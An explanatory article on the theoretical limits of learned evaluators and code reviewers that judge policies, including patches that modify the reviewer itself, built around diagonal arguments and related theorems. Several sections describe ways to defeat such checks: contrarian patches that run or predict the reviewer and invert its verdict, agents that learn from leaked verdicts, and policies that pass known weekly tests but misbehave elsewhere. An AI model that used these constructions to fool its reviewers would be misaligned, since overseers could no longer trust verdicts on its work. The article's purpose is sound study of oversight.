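# Can a learned evaluator score every policy, including its own?

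## What does it mean for an evaluator to score every policy?

In machine learning, an evaluator is any procedure that assigns a score or a verdict to an output, or to the system that produced it. Developers of language models use evaluators during training, to push the model towards some kinds of answer and away from others, and afterwards, to check its work, since a model can write far more than people have time to read. The evaluator is often a neural network too, and sometimes it is the same network whose work it checks. Could any evaluator correctly judge everything it might be given, including systems that contain it? This is partly an engineering question and partly one for computability theory, the branch of logic that studies which problems a program can solve.

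### Policies, reward models and judges

A policy is a rule or program that maps what a system observes to what it does or writes. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat, whose policy might be to turn the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. For a language model, the observation is a prompt and the action is the whole reply. Strictly, the policy gives each observation a probability distribution over actions, so the same prompt can lead to different replies. When Claude, Anthropic's AI model, works as a coding agent, it is a policy that observes a request and a body of code and writes changes to the code. According to Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company was merging as of May.

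A reward model is a network that developers train, usually on human comparisons, to give outputs a numerical score. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on reasoning models from the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a typical one. Its developers took an existing chat model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and added a linear layer that turns the network's last internal state into a single number. For training they used pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a label for the reply that people preferred. The standard recipe treats each label as a noisy sign of a hidden difference in quality, following a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

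P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores the network gives the two replies. If it scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the formula predicts that people choose A about 82% of the time. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising the negative logarithm of each choice's predicted probability, which in this example is about 0.2 if people chose A and about 1.7 if they chose B. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

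The predicted preferences depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score changes none of them, so a score of 2.0 means nothing without another score to compare it with. This is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends testing a reward model on comparisons outside its training data, and on the behaviour that results from using it, instead of reading its raw score as an absolute measure.

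A judge is a language model that someone prompts or trains to grade outputs. Lambert reproduces a well-known judge prompt with instructions to compare two answers, ignore their order and length, give a brief explanation, and then choose the first answer, the second, or a tie. Anthropic uses a Claude judge to decide whether a coding session succeeded, meaning that the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. Reward models and judges are both evaluators, and the arguments about what an evaluator can get right apply to either.

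### A reviewer that reads patches to itself

A software company might have a coding agent and a code-review model. The agent proposes patches, which are changes to the company's code, and the reviewer returns "accept" or "reject" for each one. The company keeps all its code in one place, including the reviewer's prompt, the tools it calls and the script that sends it patches, so some patches change the reviewer.

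Some companies already come close to this. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI automatically reviews every internal pull request (a request to merge a patch), and that the same underlying model both writes and reviews code. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a more intensive version, in which a team of agents reviews nearly every pull request at the company.

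At least in research, some patches change the reviewer itself. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a search procedure that repeatedly edits a codebase containing both a coder and a reviewer, and keeps a growing archive of the variants. On the coding benchmark DeepSWE, 83% of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and the reviewer share; on Polyglot, 90% did. But the reviewer in use stays frozen until a checkpoint, when a challenger can replace it by doing better on a fixed set of patches already labeled "accepted" or "rejected".

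### One output or a whole policy

A patch is a finite piece of text, and a reward model scores it as text, for example on whether it is readable or whether an experienced engineer would prefer it to another patch. But a patch also turns one program into another, and a program is a policy. Whether the new program is better than the old one depends on what it does with all the inputs it may receive, most of which don't appear in the patch.

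The true score is the value the evaluator should report, whether or not anything can compute it. For a policy in reinforcement learning, the usual true score is the average reward over everything the policy might encounter. Lambert notes that in practice nobody computes this average exactly. Developers instead sample some prompts, let the policy reply, score the replies and take the mean.

How good that estimate is depends on how the true score is defined. Suppose a patch rewrites the function that calculates customers' refunds, and the new version goes wrong on one input in ten thousand. A thousand random tests would all pass about 90% of the time. If the true score is average correctness, it is 0.9999, and a perfect test result is off by only 0.0001. If the true score is 1 for a program that never pays a wrong refund and 0 for any other, it is 0, but the tests will usually give an estimate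 of 1. Much of the optimism about learned evaluators is based on true scores that measure average performance, while much of the pessimism is based on true scores that require a guarantee of no failures.

Some programs never finish, which creates a further problem that no amount of sampling can solve. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) uses a deliberately simple true score, which is 1 if the program, started on the input 0, eventually halts and prints 1, and 0 otherwise. There is only one input to test, but someone who has watched the program run for an hour with no result cannot tell whether it will run forever or needs another minute. No general procedure computes this score. The paper therefore requires the evaluator to be a procedure that halts with an answer, but does not require the true score to be computable at all.

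### Answering, being right, and covering everything

The phrase "can score every policy" combines three demands. The evaluator must always return a score, the score must be correct, and the evaluator's domain (the set of cases it has to handle) must include every policy that could be generated.

An evaluator is total if it returns an answer on every input, whether or not the answer is right. Making a trained network total takes little extra work. A reward model passes text through a fixed stack of layers and produces a number, whether the text is a working patch, a sonnet or a page of random characters. Engineers do have to truncate text that exceeds the network's input limit, and a judge that reasons at length before answering needs a cap on its reasoning and a default verdict for when it reaches the cap. Nobody in the debate denies that an evaluator with these provisions is total. Totality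 is a weak property, though, since a program that prints 7 for every input also has it.

Being right splits into two halves. An evaluator is sound if it never approves something that does not deserve approval, and complete if it never rejects something that does. Moser and colleagues state this for updates. Let p be the current program, q the program after the patch, J the true score, and V(p, q) the verdict, with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Then:

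- V is sound if V(p, q) = 1 always implies J(q) > J(p).
- V is complete if J(q) > J(p) always implies V(p, q) = 1.

A reviewer can be perfectly sound by rejecting every patch, or perfectly complete by accepting every patch, so a score for only one of these properties doesn't show how good the reviewer is. For example, Anthropic found in retrospect that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. This figure measures only soundness, and a reviewer that rejected every change would have scored 100%.

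OpenAI's reviewer is an example of this trade-off. It comments on patches instead of blocking them, but one can read its silence as acceptance. Trębacz and colleagues accepted that it would miss some real bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that raises too many. In the terms above, they gave up some soundness to get closer to completeness. They made the opposite choice for the automated checks used in training the code-writing model, where they try to catch as many errors as possible and tolerate the false alarms. They warn that a single verifier doing both jobs risks failing at both.

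A large domain is a problem only when the property is hard to judge and the domain contains difficult cases. A network with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) can write 10^1000 different patches of 200 tokens each. By comparison, OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model that set the pattern for this kind of training, had a reward model trained on comparisons from about 33,000 prompts. Nearly every patch the reviewer could be given is unlike anything in its training data. Yet a ten-line program can determine without error, for every one of those patches, whether it contains an even number of characters.

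A domain of all programs includes patches that run the reviewer and then act on its verdict, and a coding agent could write one. The diagonal argument, a proof that constructs a failing case for any proposed evaluator, starts from a patch like that. If the reviewer only had to handle patches that correct spelling in comments, no such patch would arise, and a total reviewer could be right every time. So the dispute is mainly over whether an evaluator can be always correct and also cover a broad domain.

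Training makes it hard to keep the domain small. When developers optimise a policy against a reward model, each round of training produces a slightly different policy, whose outputs may look less and less like the ones people compared. An evaluator that was reliable on the original outputs may fail on the new ones.

### Three senses of "its own"

People who ask whether an evaluator can judge "its own" work may have quite different situations in mind.

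When people talk about an evaluator scoring its own policy, they often mean that it reviews work written by the same model. At OpenAI, for example, the reviewer and the coding agent share the same weights, the numbers that training sets inside a network. This isn't a paradox, but the two may share blind spots. A model that misunderstands a software library while writing a patch may misunderstand it again while reviewing one. Researchers can measure how often this happens.

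A policy can also run the evaluator or predict its verdict. The clearest example is the patch that calls the reviewer and acts on the verdict, whoever wrote it. Moser and colleagues point out that the patch's author may not need to query the reviewer, because a record of past acceptances and rejections, or a few leaked review comments, may be enough to build a model that predicts the verdict. A patch to the reviewer's prompt is a weaker case, because the program under review then contains the reviewer but nothing in it has to react to the verdict.

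Sometimes an evaluator has to score verdicts. A patch to a reviewer's prompt, for example, is an improvement if the new reviewer would give better verdicts than the old one. To assess the patch, the old reviewer has to grade verdicts, some of which will contradict its own. If it takes its own verdicts as the standard, it will treat every patch that corrects one of its mistakes as introducing one. Iacob and colleagues avoid this by excluding the old reviewer from the decision and scoring new reviewers on an anchor, which is evidence from outside the loop, such as human labels or tests that a computer can run.

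These situations can occur separately. A human can write a patch that calls the reviewer, and the reviewer's own weights can produce a patch unrelated to reviewing. Evidence about one situation does not carry over to the others. For example, the diagonal argument can't be used to predict whether a model will overrate its own prose, and an experiment showing that it does would have no bearing on the argument.

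### Where the disagreement lies

*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) argues that no verifier for a self-modifying system able to run any program can be at once sound, complete and certain to return an answer. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accepts that a correct verifier can exist for a system at any one moment, but argues that it is difficult to certify in advance that the verifier will stay correct after the system rewrites itself.

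Others think evaluators can avoid this problem if they use probabilities or keep learning. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) studies procedures that estimate how likely a mathematical statement is to be true, given arguments about it. It finds that a self-referential sentence rules out one form of soundness but not weaker goals. Iacob and colleagues let the reviewer improve along with the coder.

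A third camp accepts the theorem but thinks other problems arise first in practice. Moser and colleagues, who prove a version of the theorem themselves, show that time limits and a finite list of candidates remove the obstacle but leave a gap between the time-limited score and the true one. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues argue in a blog post on their system that a self-improving agent gets only as good as the test that scores it.

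## How does the diagonal argument show that some policy must be misjudged?

The argument starts from a table. Suppose four evaluators each return "accept" or "reject" for four policies, with these results:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | **accept** | reject | accept | accept |
| Evaluator 2 | accept | **accept** | reject | reject |
| Evaluator 3 | reject | reject | **reject** | accept |
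| Evaluator 4 | accept | reject | reject | **accept** |

The diagonal, in bold, reads accept, accept, reject, accept. Flipping every entry gives reject, reject, accept, reject. None of the four evaluators returned this list, because it differs from Evaluator 1's verdict on Policy 1, from Evaluator 2's on Policy 2, and so on. Adding a fifth evaluator and a fifth policy still leaves the flipped diagonal unmatched, because it gains a fifth entry that differs from the new evaluator's verdict on the new policy.

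According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), Georg Cantor invented this method in 1891 and applied it to infinite collections. Each infinite row of accepts and rejects corresponds to a set of whole numbers, the numbers of the policies marked "accept". The flipped diagonal of any infinite list of such rows is missing from that list, so no list, even an infinite one, contains every set of whole numbers.

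This proves that there is a list of verdicts that none of the evaluators returns, but it doesn't yet show that any evaluator is wrong, because the list itself may be wrong. For example, it may reject Policy 1 when Policy 1 deserves acceptance. To show that every evaluator misjudges some policy, we have to find policies for which the flipped diagonal is the correct row, so that Policy 1 deserves the opposite of Evaluator 1's verdict, Policy 2 the opposite of Evaluator 2's, and so on.

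### The contrarian policy

A contrarian policy consults the evaluator's verdict on itself and then makes that verdict false. Take the software company whose reviewer sits in the same codebase as everything else, and suppose its refund function currently pays every customer the wrong amount. A coding agent could propose a new refund function that works like this:

1. Run the reviewer on this patch.
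2. If the verdict is "accept", pay the wrong refund.
3. If the verdict is "reject", pay the right refund.

The reviewer misjudges the patch either way, because the new function is as bad as the old one if the reviewer accepts the patch, and would have paid everyone correctly if the reviewer rejects it.

Even if the reviewer could accurately explain all three steps of the patch, either verdict it gave would be wrong. An experienced engineer would sensibly reject the patch for being bizarre, but that would be a mistake if the true score counts only correct refunds.

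A different reviewer could judge this patch correctly by running the original reviewer, getting "reject", and accepting the patch. The company could also add an exception to the original reviewer so that it accepts this exact patch. The exception works if the patch carries its own copy of the old reviewer. But adding it creates a new reviewer, which would misjudge a similar patch that carries a copy of the new reviewer instead.

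Self-reference alone doesn't cause the failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the liar sentence, "This sentence is not true", with the sentence "This sentence is true", which leads to no contradiction. Similarly, a patch could pay the right refund if accepted and the wrong one if rejected. This patch refers to itself as much as the contrarian patch does, but the reviewer is right whichever verdict it gives.

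### How a program gets hold of its own code

To run the reviewer on itself, the patch has to supply its own complete text. In a real codebase, it could read the file from disk, but the mathematical argument can't assume a disk. The patch also can't simply contain a copy of itself, because a finite string is always longer than any of its proper parts, as Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*.

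The solution is to store a template and the instructions for completing it. Programmers call a program that prints its own code a quine, and in Python one line is enough:

`s = 's = %r; print(s %% s)'; print(s % s)`

The text inside the outer quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with a blank, `%r`, where the template itself goes. The final instruction fills the blank with the template, including its quotation marks, and prints the result. (Python turns `%%` in a template into a single percent sign.) A program that can print its own code can also pass that code to a reviewer.

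Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938, makes this trick general. Write run(e, x) for the result of running program e on input x. Let f be any mechanical procedure that turns a program text into another program text and always finishes. Then there is a program e such that, for every input x,

run(e, x) = run(f(e), x)

The two programs behave identically, though their texts may differ. If f turns a text into a program that prints that text, then e is a quine. If f turns a text into a program that runs the reviewer on that text and does the opposite of what the verdict implies, then e is a contrarian policy.

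For any program text m, let d(m) be the program that runs m on m's own text, treats the result as a program, and runs that program on whatever input d(m) received. Writing d(m) only takes copying and pasting, even if running m on itself would never finish. Now choose m to be the program that takes a text x and returns f(d(x)), and let e be d(m). When e starts, it runs m on m and gets f(d(m)), which is f(e). It then runs f(e) on its input, so e behaves exactly as f(e) does. This is Cantor's method again, because running a program on its own text corresponds to a diagonal entry in a table with programs as rows and texts as columns.

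### No evaluator is both sound and complete

Moser and colleagues turn the contrarian policy into a theorem about approving updates. Their paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to examine it, but the risk of an error in the main proofs is low. They describe their techniques as classical and present the formal model of a system that updates itself subject to approval as their new contribution. Theorems 1 to 3 are also formalised in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, although Lean can't check whether the definitions fit real reviewers.

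Theorem 1 uses the simple true score J from earlier, which is 1 if a program prints 1 on the input 0, and 0 otherwise. According to the theorem, no total computable evaluator V, meaning a program that always returns a verdict V(p, q), is both sound and complete.

To prove it, take any total computable V, and let p be a program that prints 0, so that J(p) = 0. Let f be the procedure that turns a text e into the following program: on input 0, compute V(p, e), then print 0 if the verdict is 1 and print 1 if the verdict is 0. By the recursion theorem, some program q behaves exactly like f(q). There are two cases:

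- V(p, q) = 1. Then q prints 0, so J(q) = 0, which is no higher than J(p). V has accepted something that is not an improvement, so it is not sound.
- V(p, q) = 0. Then q prints 1, so J(q) = 1, which is higher than J(p). V has rejected an improvement, so it is not complete.

The proof uses the totality of V only to ensure that q halts. Because q must wait for V's verdict before printing anything, it would never halt if V never returned one. J(q) would then be 0, and V would not have made a mistake.

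Every total evaluator therefore fails on infinitely many pairs of programs. If V failed on only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of the right answers for those pairs, and the result would be a total, sound and complete evaluator, which the theorem rules out. These failures could still be rare, and the proof doesn't show how often an evaluator would encounter one.

Asking for a rough numerical score instead of a verdict doesn't help. Suppose V gives q a score between 0 and 1 as an estimate of J(q). The program q can then print 0 if its score is at least 0.5 and print 1 if it is lower. In both cases the estimate is off by at least 0.5, so it is no better than giving every program 0.5.

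### Which true scores the proof covers

A score that depends on one input and one printed digit is very simple, but Moser and colleagues show that the proof needs only two of its properties.

The first condition is extensionality, which means that the score must depend only on what the program computes, that is, which output, if any, it gives for each input. A program's average reward in some environment and its success rate on a benchmark can both satisfy this condition. Readability and speed don't, because two programs can compute the same thing even if one is clearer or faster. The recursion theorem guarantees that q behaves like f(q), but that doesn't determine how readable or fast q is, so the proof doesn't work for those scores.

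The other condition, called attainable comparability in the paper, is that one possible behaviour must score strictly higher than another. If every program had the same score, there would be no improvements, and an evaluator that rejected everything would be sound and complete. Scores can also differ without either being higher. Suppose a score has two parts, accuracy and politeness, and one program counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on both and better on one. If the only two attainable results are "accurate and rude" and "inaccurate and polite", neither is an improvement on the other.

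When both conditions hold, the contrarian policy acts like the worse program if V accepts it and like the better program if V rejects it. V therefore misjudges the policy in both cases, by the same argument as before.

Rice's theorem gives a quicker way to reach the same conclusion. In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that no program can decide, for every program it is given, whether that program's behaviour has a certain property, unless all programs have the property or none do. "Scores higher than p" is a property of this kind. Zhang and colleagues set a threshold for a program's expected performance, assume that some programs reach it and others don't, and conclude from Rice's theorem that every total evaluator is either unsound or incomplete.

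Moser and colleagues accept that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. They argue that their proof adds the construction of a particular policy that the evaluator misjudges, while Rice's theorem only rules out a perfect evaluator. This is a fair point about the statement of Rice's theorem, but less so about its proof, since a standard textbook proof uses the recursion theorem to construct a failing program in much the same way. Their result about search goes further beyond Rice's theorem.

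### Why searching is no easier than judging

A company doesn't need a correct verdict on every patch. It might be satisfied with a program that goes through a list of proposed patches and finds a good one, skipping any that look difficult. Theorem 2 is about programs like this.

The proposals come from an enumerator, a program that can produce the first proposal, the second, and so on without end. The searcher is a total program that receives the current program p and the enumerator's code. It returns either one of the proposals or the answer "none found". The theorem asks for two things:

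- If the searcher returns a proposal, that proposal must be an improvement.
- If the list contains at least one improvement, the searcher must return a proposal.

No total computable searcher can do this for every enumerator, even though the task seems much easier than judging every candidate. The searcher needs to find only one improvement, and it can read the code that generates the proposals.

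The failing case is a list whose first entry is a contrarian program q and whose other entries are all copies of p. As before, p prints 0. This time the recursion theorem gives the enumerator access to its own code, so it can build that code into q, and q can run the searcher on the same list that q appears in. If the searcher picks q, then q prints 0. Otherwise q prints 1. That leaves the searcher with three options:

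- It can return q, which then prints 0 and is not an improvement.
- It can return a copy of p, which is not an improvement on p.
- It can return "none found", in which case q prints 1, and the searcher has missed the only improvement on the list.

Being allowed to skip difficult proposals doesn't help the searcher here, because the list contains nothing else worth choosing. If the list also contained a program that prints 1, the searcher could return that program and q would cause no problem. So Theorem 2 rules out a searcher that works for every possible source of proposals. A searcher might still do well with the patches that one particular coding agent writes, most of which don't depend on the searcher.

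Companies split this work between several programs, such as an agent that writes patches, a reviewer, and a script that passes messages between them. Moser and colleagues show that the result on verdicts still holds, because one large program can simulate all the components and their messages, and the earlier proof applies to that program. They also have to assume that replacing the agent alone can change whether the whole system succeeds. Otherwise, a contrarian agent couldn't flip the result.

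### A text about its own score

The argument also works for single outputs. Suppose a judge grades texts for truth, so that the true score is 1 for a true text and 0 for a false one, and someone submits this:

*The judge will give this text a score below 0.5.*

If the judge gives the text 0.5 or more, the text is false and should score 0. If the judge gives it less than 0.5, the text is true and should score 1. The judge's score is wrong by at least 0.5 either way.

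The argument holds even when the true score is easy to compute. The judge always returns a score, so anyone can run it and use the result to check whether the text is true, but the judge itself can't report the right answer. The same is true of the program q in Theorem 1, which always halts because V does. The diagonal argument therefore doesn't depend on programs that might run forever.

The text above resembles the liar sentence, but it isn't a paradox. The liar sentence has no consistent truth value, because it is true exactly when it isn't true. The text above is about a score, and scores can be mistaken, so the text is either true or false and the judge is wrong about it.

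One might suspect that the words "this text" are doing something illegitimate, and that a judge could refuse any text containing them. The philosopher W. V. Quine, whose name programmers borrowed for self-printing programs, found a way to do without them. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Self-reference Theorem* presents his version of the liar sentence, which has this form when adapted to the judge:

*"Gets a score below 0.5 when preceded by its own quotation" gets a score below 0.5 when preceded by its own quotation.*

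This sentence describes the text you get by writing a certain phrase in quotation marks and then writing it again without them. Following those instructions produces the sentence itself. The line of Python uses the same template trick. *Self-Reference and the Languages of Arithmetic* calls this reference by description instead of by name, and compares it to a sentence about the only sentence in bold italics on a certain page that is itself printed in bold italics on that page. This kind of self-reference would be hard for a filter to catch. "The judge will give a score below 0.5 to the only text it receives at noon today" is an ordinary prediction unless it arrives at noon, in which case it refers to itself.

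The logician Alfred Tarski used this construction in 1933 to prove that arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. Logicians give each sentence of arithmetic a code number, which lets formulas about numbers describe sentences. Suppose some formula held for exactly the code numbers of the true sentences. One could then build a sentence that is true if and only if the formula does not hold for that sentence's code number. But the formula holds for that number exactly when the sentence is true, so the sentence would be true if and only if it is false. This is a contradiction, so no such formula exists.

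Tarski's theorem applies to judges because arithmetic can describe any computation, including a judge's. If a program gave scores of 0.5 or more to the true sentences of arithmetic and to no others, then "the program gives this sentence at least 0.5" would translate into the formula that Tarski ruled out. His theorem also rules out definitions of truth that no program could carry out. Tarski's response was to define truth for one language inside a richer one, much like bringing in a second reviewer to judge patches that call the first. This works, but the richer language can't define its own truth either.

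The argument for single texts applies only when the true score depends on the judge's verdict. A typical reward model estimates which replies people would prefer. People may find the sentence about the judge clever or irritating, but their opinion doesn't reverse when the reward model changes its score, so the argument doesn't apply here.

### Randomness, secrecy and memory

The evaluator in Theorem 1 always gives the same verdict on the same pair, and the contrarian policy contains a copy of it. Real evaluators may use randomness, have hidden workings or store information from earlier cases. Moser and colleagues argue that none of these differences restores the guarantee.

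Randomising the evaluator doesn't avoid the contradiction, even though a contrarian policy can't predict coin tosses and so can't reliably do the opposite of the verdict. Proposition 1 of the paper shows that there is no randomised evaluator that halts however its coins land, accepts every improvement with probability at least 2/3, and accepts anything else with probability at most 1/3. Since such an evaluator would always halt, only finitely many sequences of coin tosses would matter for any given pair of programs. If it tossed ten coins, for example, there would be 1,024. A deterministic program could try every sequence, compute the exact probability of acceptance, and accept if it is at least 1/2. That program would be total, sound and complete, which contradicts Theorem 1.

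The contrarian policy can do the same calculation to find which verdict is more likely, then make that verdict wrong, so it doesn't have to guess how the coins will land. The proof also works for an evaluator that is only 51% reliable on every pair, but it doesn't rule out one that accepts the contrarian policy exactly half the time. Reflective oracles, idealised devices that may answer at random in borderline cases, use this exception.

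If nobody outside the company can see the reviewer's code, an attacker can't copy it into a patch, and Moser and colleagues agree that secrecy defends against that attacker. But the failing patch exists as a possible text whether or not anyone knows how to write it, so it would still be false to claim that the reviewer is right about every patch. The protection also wears off if the coding agent sees enough verdicts to predict new ones.

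An evaluator with memory can learn from being fooled, but it still misjudges some patch. Its verdict, V(p, q, s), depends on the pair of programs and on the state s of its memory. With s fixed at its current value, V is an ordinary evaluator of two programs, so Theorem 1 supplies a patch that it gets wrong. Once the evaluator has learned to handle that patch, its memory is in a new state, and there is a different patch that it gets wrong. The same is true of a reviewer that a company retrains every week on the mistakes it has found. The reviewer may get better at judging the patches that engineers and coding agents send it, but each week's version still misjudges some contrarian patch.

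## Which assumptions does the argument need, and do real systems meet them?

The proof that every evaluator misjudges some policy needs four assumptions: programs can run without a time limit, the evaluator must judge all of them, a program can compute the evaluator's verdict on that program, and a single wrong verdict counts as failure. Real systems often don't meet at least one of these assumptions. But an evaluator that the proof doesn't cover may still judge policies poorly, or it may be reliable only for a score that doesn't measure what people wanted.

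### Finite lists and lookup tables

Suppose the evaluator only has to judge the programs on a finite list. A table of their true scores exists, even if some of the programs run forever and nobody knows how to fill the table in. An evaluator that looks up its answers in that table is total, sound and complete for the list. Theorem 1 of Moser and colleagues still gives a contrarian program for this evaluator, but that program can't be on the list, because the evaluator is right about every program there.

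The true scores have to be fixed before anyone fills in the table. In a real codebase, a patch can call whichever reviewer the company has installed with a few lines of code, without carrying its own copy. If the company installs the table as its reviewer, such a patch can look up its own entry and do the opposite of what the entry implies, so either entry would be wrong. The sentence "The judge will give this text a score below 0.5" causes the same problem and is short enough to be on almost any list of texts.

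Even with fixed scores, the table is possible only in theory. It would need an entry for each of the 10^1000 possible patches of 200 tokens, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. A reward model is in effect an attempt to compress the table into a few billion numbers, using the small fraction of entries that people have labelled. No result in computability theory implies that this must fail or that it will work.

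### What a time limit changes

Developers usually cap how long a test or an agent may run. Theorem 3 of Moser and colleagues shows how an evaluator benefits when the score includes such a cap. The bounded score J_T(p) is 1 if program p halts within T steps on input 0 and prints 1. Otherwise, it is 0. Anyone can compute this score by running p for up to T steps and checking the result.

The theorem also limits the search to B proposals and allows T_E steps for generating each one. The searcher then works as follows:

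1. Run the current program for at most T steps and record its bounded score.
2. Run the enumerator for at most T_E steps to get the next proposal, and skip that proposal if it takes longer.
3. Run the proposal for at most T steps, and return it if its bounded score beats the current program's.
4. After B proposals without success, return "none found".

With T and T_E both at a million steps and B at 100, the searcher simulates at most 201 million steps, so it always finishes. Anything it returns is an improvement under the bounded score. If all the proposals arrive in time and at least one is an improvement, it returns one. Theorem 2 showed that no searcher can guarantee both properties for the unlimited score.

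The contrarian program fails here because it runs out of time. Suppose it is the first proposal and could finish in t steps, within the limit. It has to run the searcher, and the searcher has to simulate all t of those steps. The contrarian program would therefore take more than t steps, which is a contradiction. So it exceeds the limit, its bounded score is 0, and the searcher correctly passes over it.

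A program that predicts the verdict without running the searcher does no better. If it could predict its own verdict in time and then do the opposite, the searcher would be wrong about its bounded score. That can't happen, because the searcher has run the program. Complexity theorists use the same reasoning to prove that programs with more time can solve problems that programs with less time cannot.

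The limits can vary, as long as the searcher can compute each one before it starts. For example, a company could allow more time for longer programs. The diagonal argument applies again only when the score depends on behaviour beyond every limit the searcher has set in advance.

The method needs further restrictions to cover agents that exchange messages with users or tools. Moser and colleagues show that it works for these agents if there are finitely many possible actions and observations, a fixed number of rounds, a time limit for each round, and probabilities and rewards that are all exact fractions. The evaluator can then compute the average reward exactly by going through every possible interaction. With ten possible observations per round and twenty rounds, there are up to 10^20 interactions. If rewards are instead real numbers that a program can only approximate, the evaluator may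 never be able to determine whether two scores are equal or differ in some distant decimal place. It could still accept only updates that score higher by a clear margin, but it would miss small improvements.

### Why the evaluator can't score itself

The searcher in Theorem 3 can take much longer than T steps, so it is not one of the programs it can score properly. If someone proposed a better searcher as an update and tested it on a long list of slow programs, it would time out and get a 0 even if its answers were correct. The company could raise the limit to a billion steps, but the searcher that enforces the new limit could need about 200 billion steps and would then time out too.

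*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a regress of computers. Checking a finite computer takes a much bigger one, which in turn needs an even bigger one to check it, so the biggest computer is always unchecked.

The regress is real, but it mostly requires more time rather than more memory. A computer with M bits of memory has 2^M possible states. If it is still running after 2^M steps without outside input, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. A checker can therefore determine whether it halts by simulating it and counting the steps, which takes roughly twice the memory. But the checker may have to count to about 10^90 for a computer with just 300 bits, enough to store fewer than forty letters. An evaluator that only has to run a program on one input for a limited time needs only a little longer than the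 program does.

Many real evaluators run for less time than the policies they score, which is the reverse of what the argument needs. A reviewer might spend ten minutes on a patch to software that will run for years, and the patched software would have plenty of time to run the reviewer. Theorem 3 protects an evaluator that runs every proposal up to the time limit, but not one that spends ten seconds reading the code. A contrarian patch could run that ten-second reviewer, reverse its verdict and still finish within a one-minute limit, so the reviewer would be wrong about the patch even under the bounded score.

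### Five accepted updates that halve the true score

An evaluator that is always right about the bounded score can still approve a series of changes for the worse. Moser and colleagues construct an example in Proposition 2. Suppose a program has ten tasks, numbered 0 to 9, and should print 1 on each. The true score counts the tasks it gets right, however long it takes, while the bounded score counts only those it gets right within T steps.

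After i updates, the program prints 1 immediately on the first i tasks and prints 0 on the last i. On the tasks in between, it waits for T + 1 steps and then prints 1. The scores change like this:

| Updates accepted | Right, in time | Right, too late | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
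| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each update speeds up one task and breaks another. Both tasks had been too slow to count toward the bounded score, so the evaluator records a gain of one and no loss. Over five updates, the bounded score rises from 0 to 5 while the true score falls from 10 to 5. None of the programs refers to the evaluator, and this can happen without anyone trying to fool it.

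How bad this is depends on whether slow answers are useful. If a customer leaves the page after ten seconds, a correct refund calculation that takes a minute is useless, and the company should care about the bounded score. If the calculation runs overnight, the company has lost half of its correct refunds. The proposition doesn't show that a real coding agent would produce such a series. An agent could instead propose a patch that makes all ten tasks fast, which would raise the bounded score to 10 without breaking anything.

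Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer time limit. In the example, any limit long enough to include the waiting time would expose the loss. They do not establish how fast the true score can fall when the source of the proposals adapts to the schedule of these longer evaluations.

### Keeping the verdict out of reach

The contrarian construction also fails if the policy cannot compute or predict the verdict, though Moser and colleagues regard this as a strong restriction.

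A company can't enforce the restriction just by inspecting patches. Whether a program computes the reviewer's verdicts is a fact about its behaviour, so by Rice's theorem no checker can correctly decide this for every program. But the company can run the refund function somewhere with no network connection and too little memory to hold the reviewer. A reviewer with 72 billion parameters takes up about 144 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while a refund function needs very little memory.

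A coding agent is harder to isolate because it has to read the codebase and may have learned from the reviewer's verdicts in training.

### Accepting some mistakes

A company might be satisfied with a reviewer that is right about 99% of the patches its coding agent writes. The diagonal argument doesn't rule this out, because it doesn't establish how often the reviewer will be wrong. The company can also measure the error rate. If it checks 1,000 randomly chosen patches and finds no wrong verdicts, it can be 95% confident that the reviewer errs on fewer than about 0.3% of the agent's patches. It would have to measure again after retraining the agent.

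Tests can't provide a guarantee as easily. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) points out that for any finite set of tests, some policy passes all of them and fails catastrophically on an untested input. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* extends this to systems that change over time. Someone who knows which inputs the evaluator will test each week can build a series of versions, each of which passes that week's tests and misbehaves on the other inputs. These policies only need to behave well on the tested inputs, so they don't need to run the evaluator.

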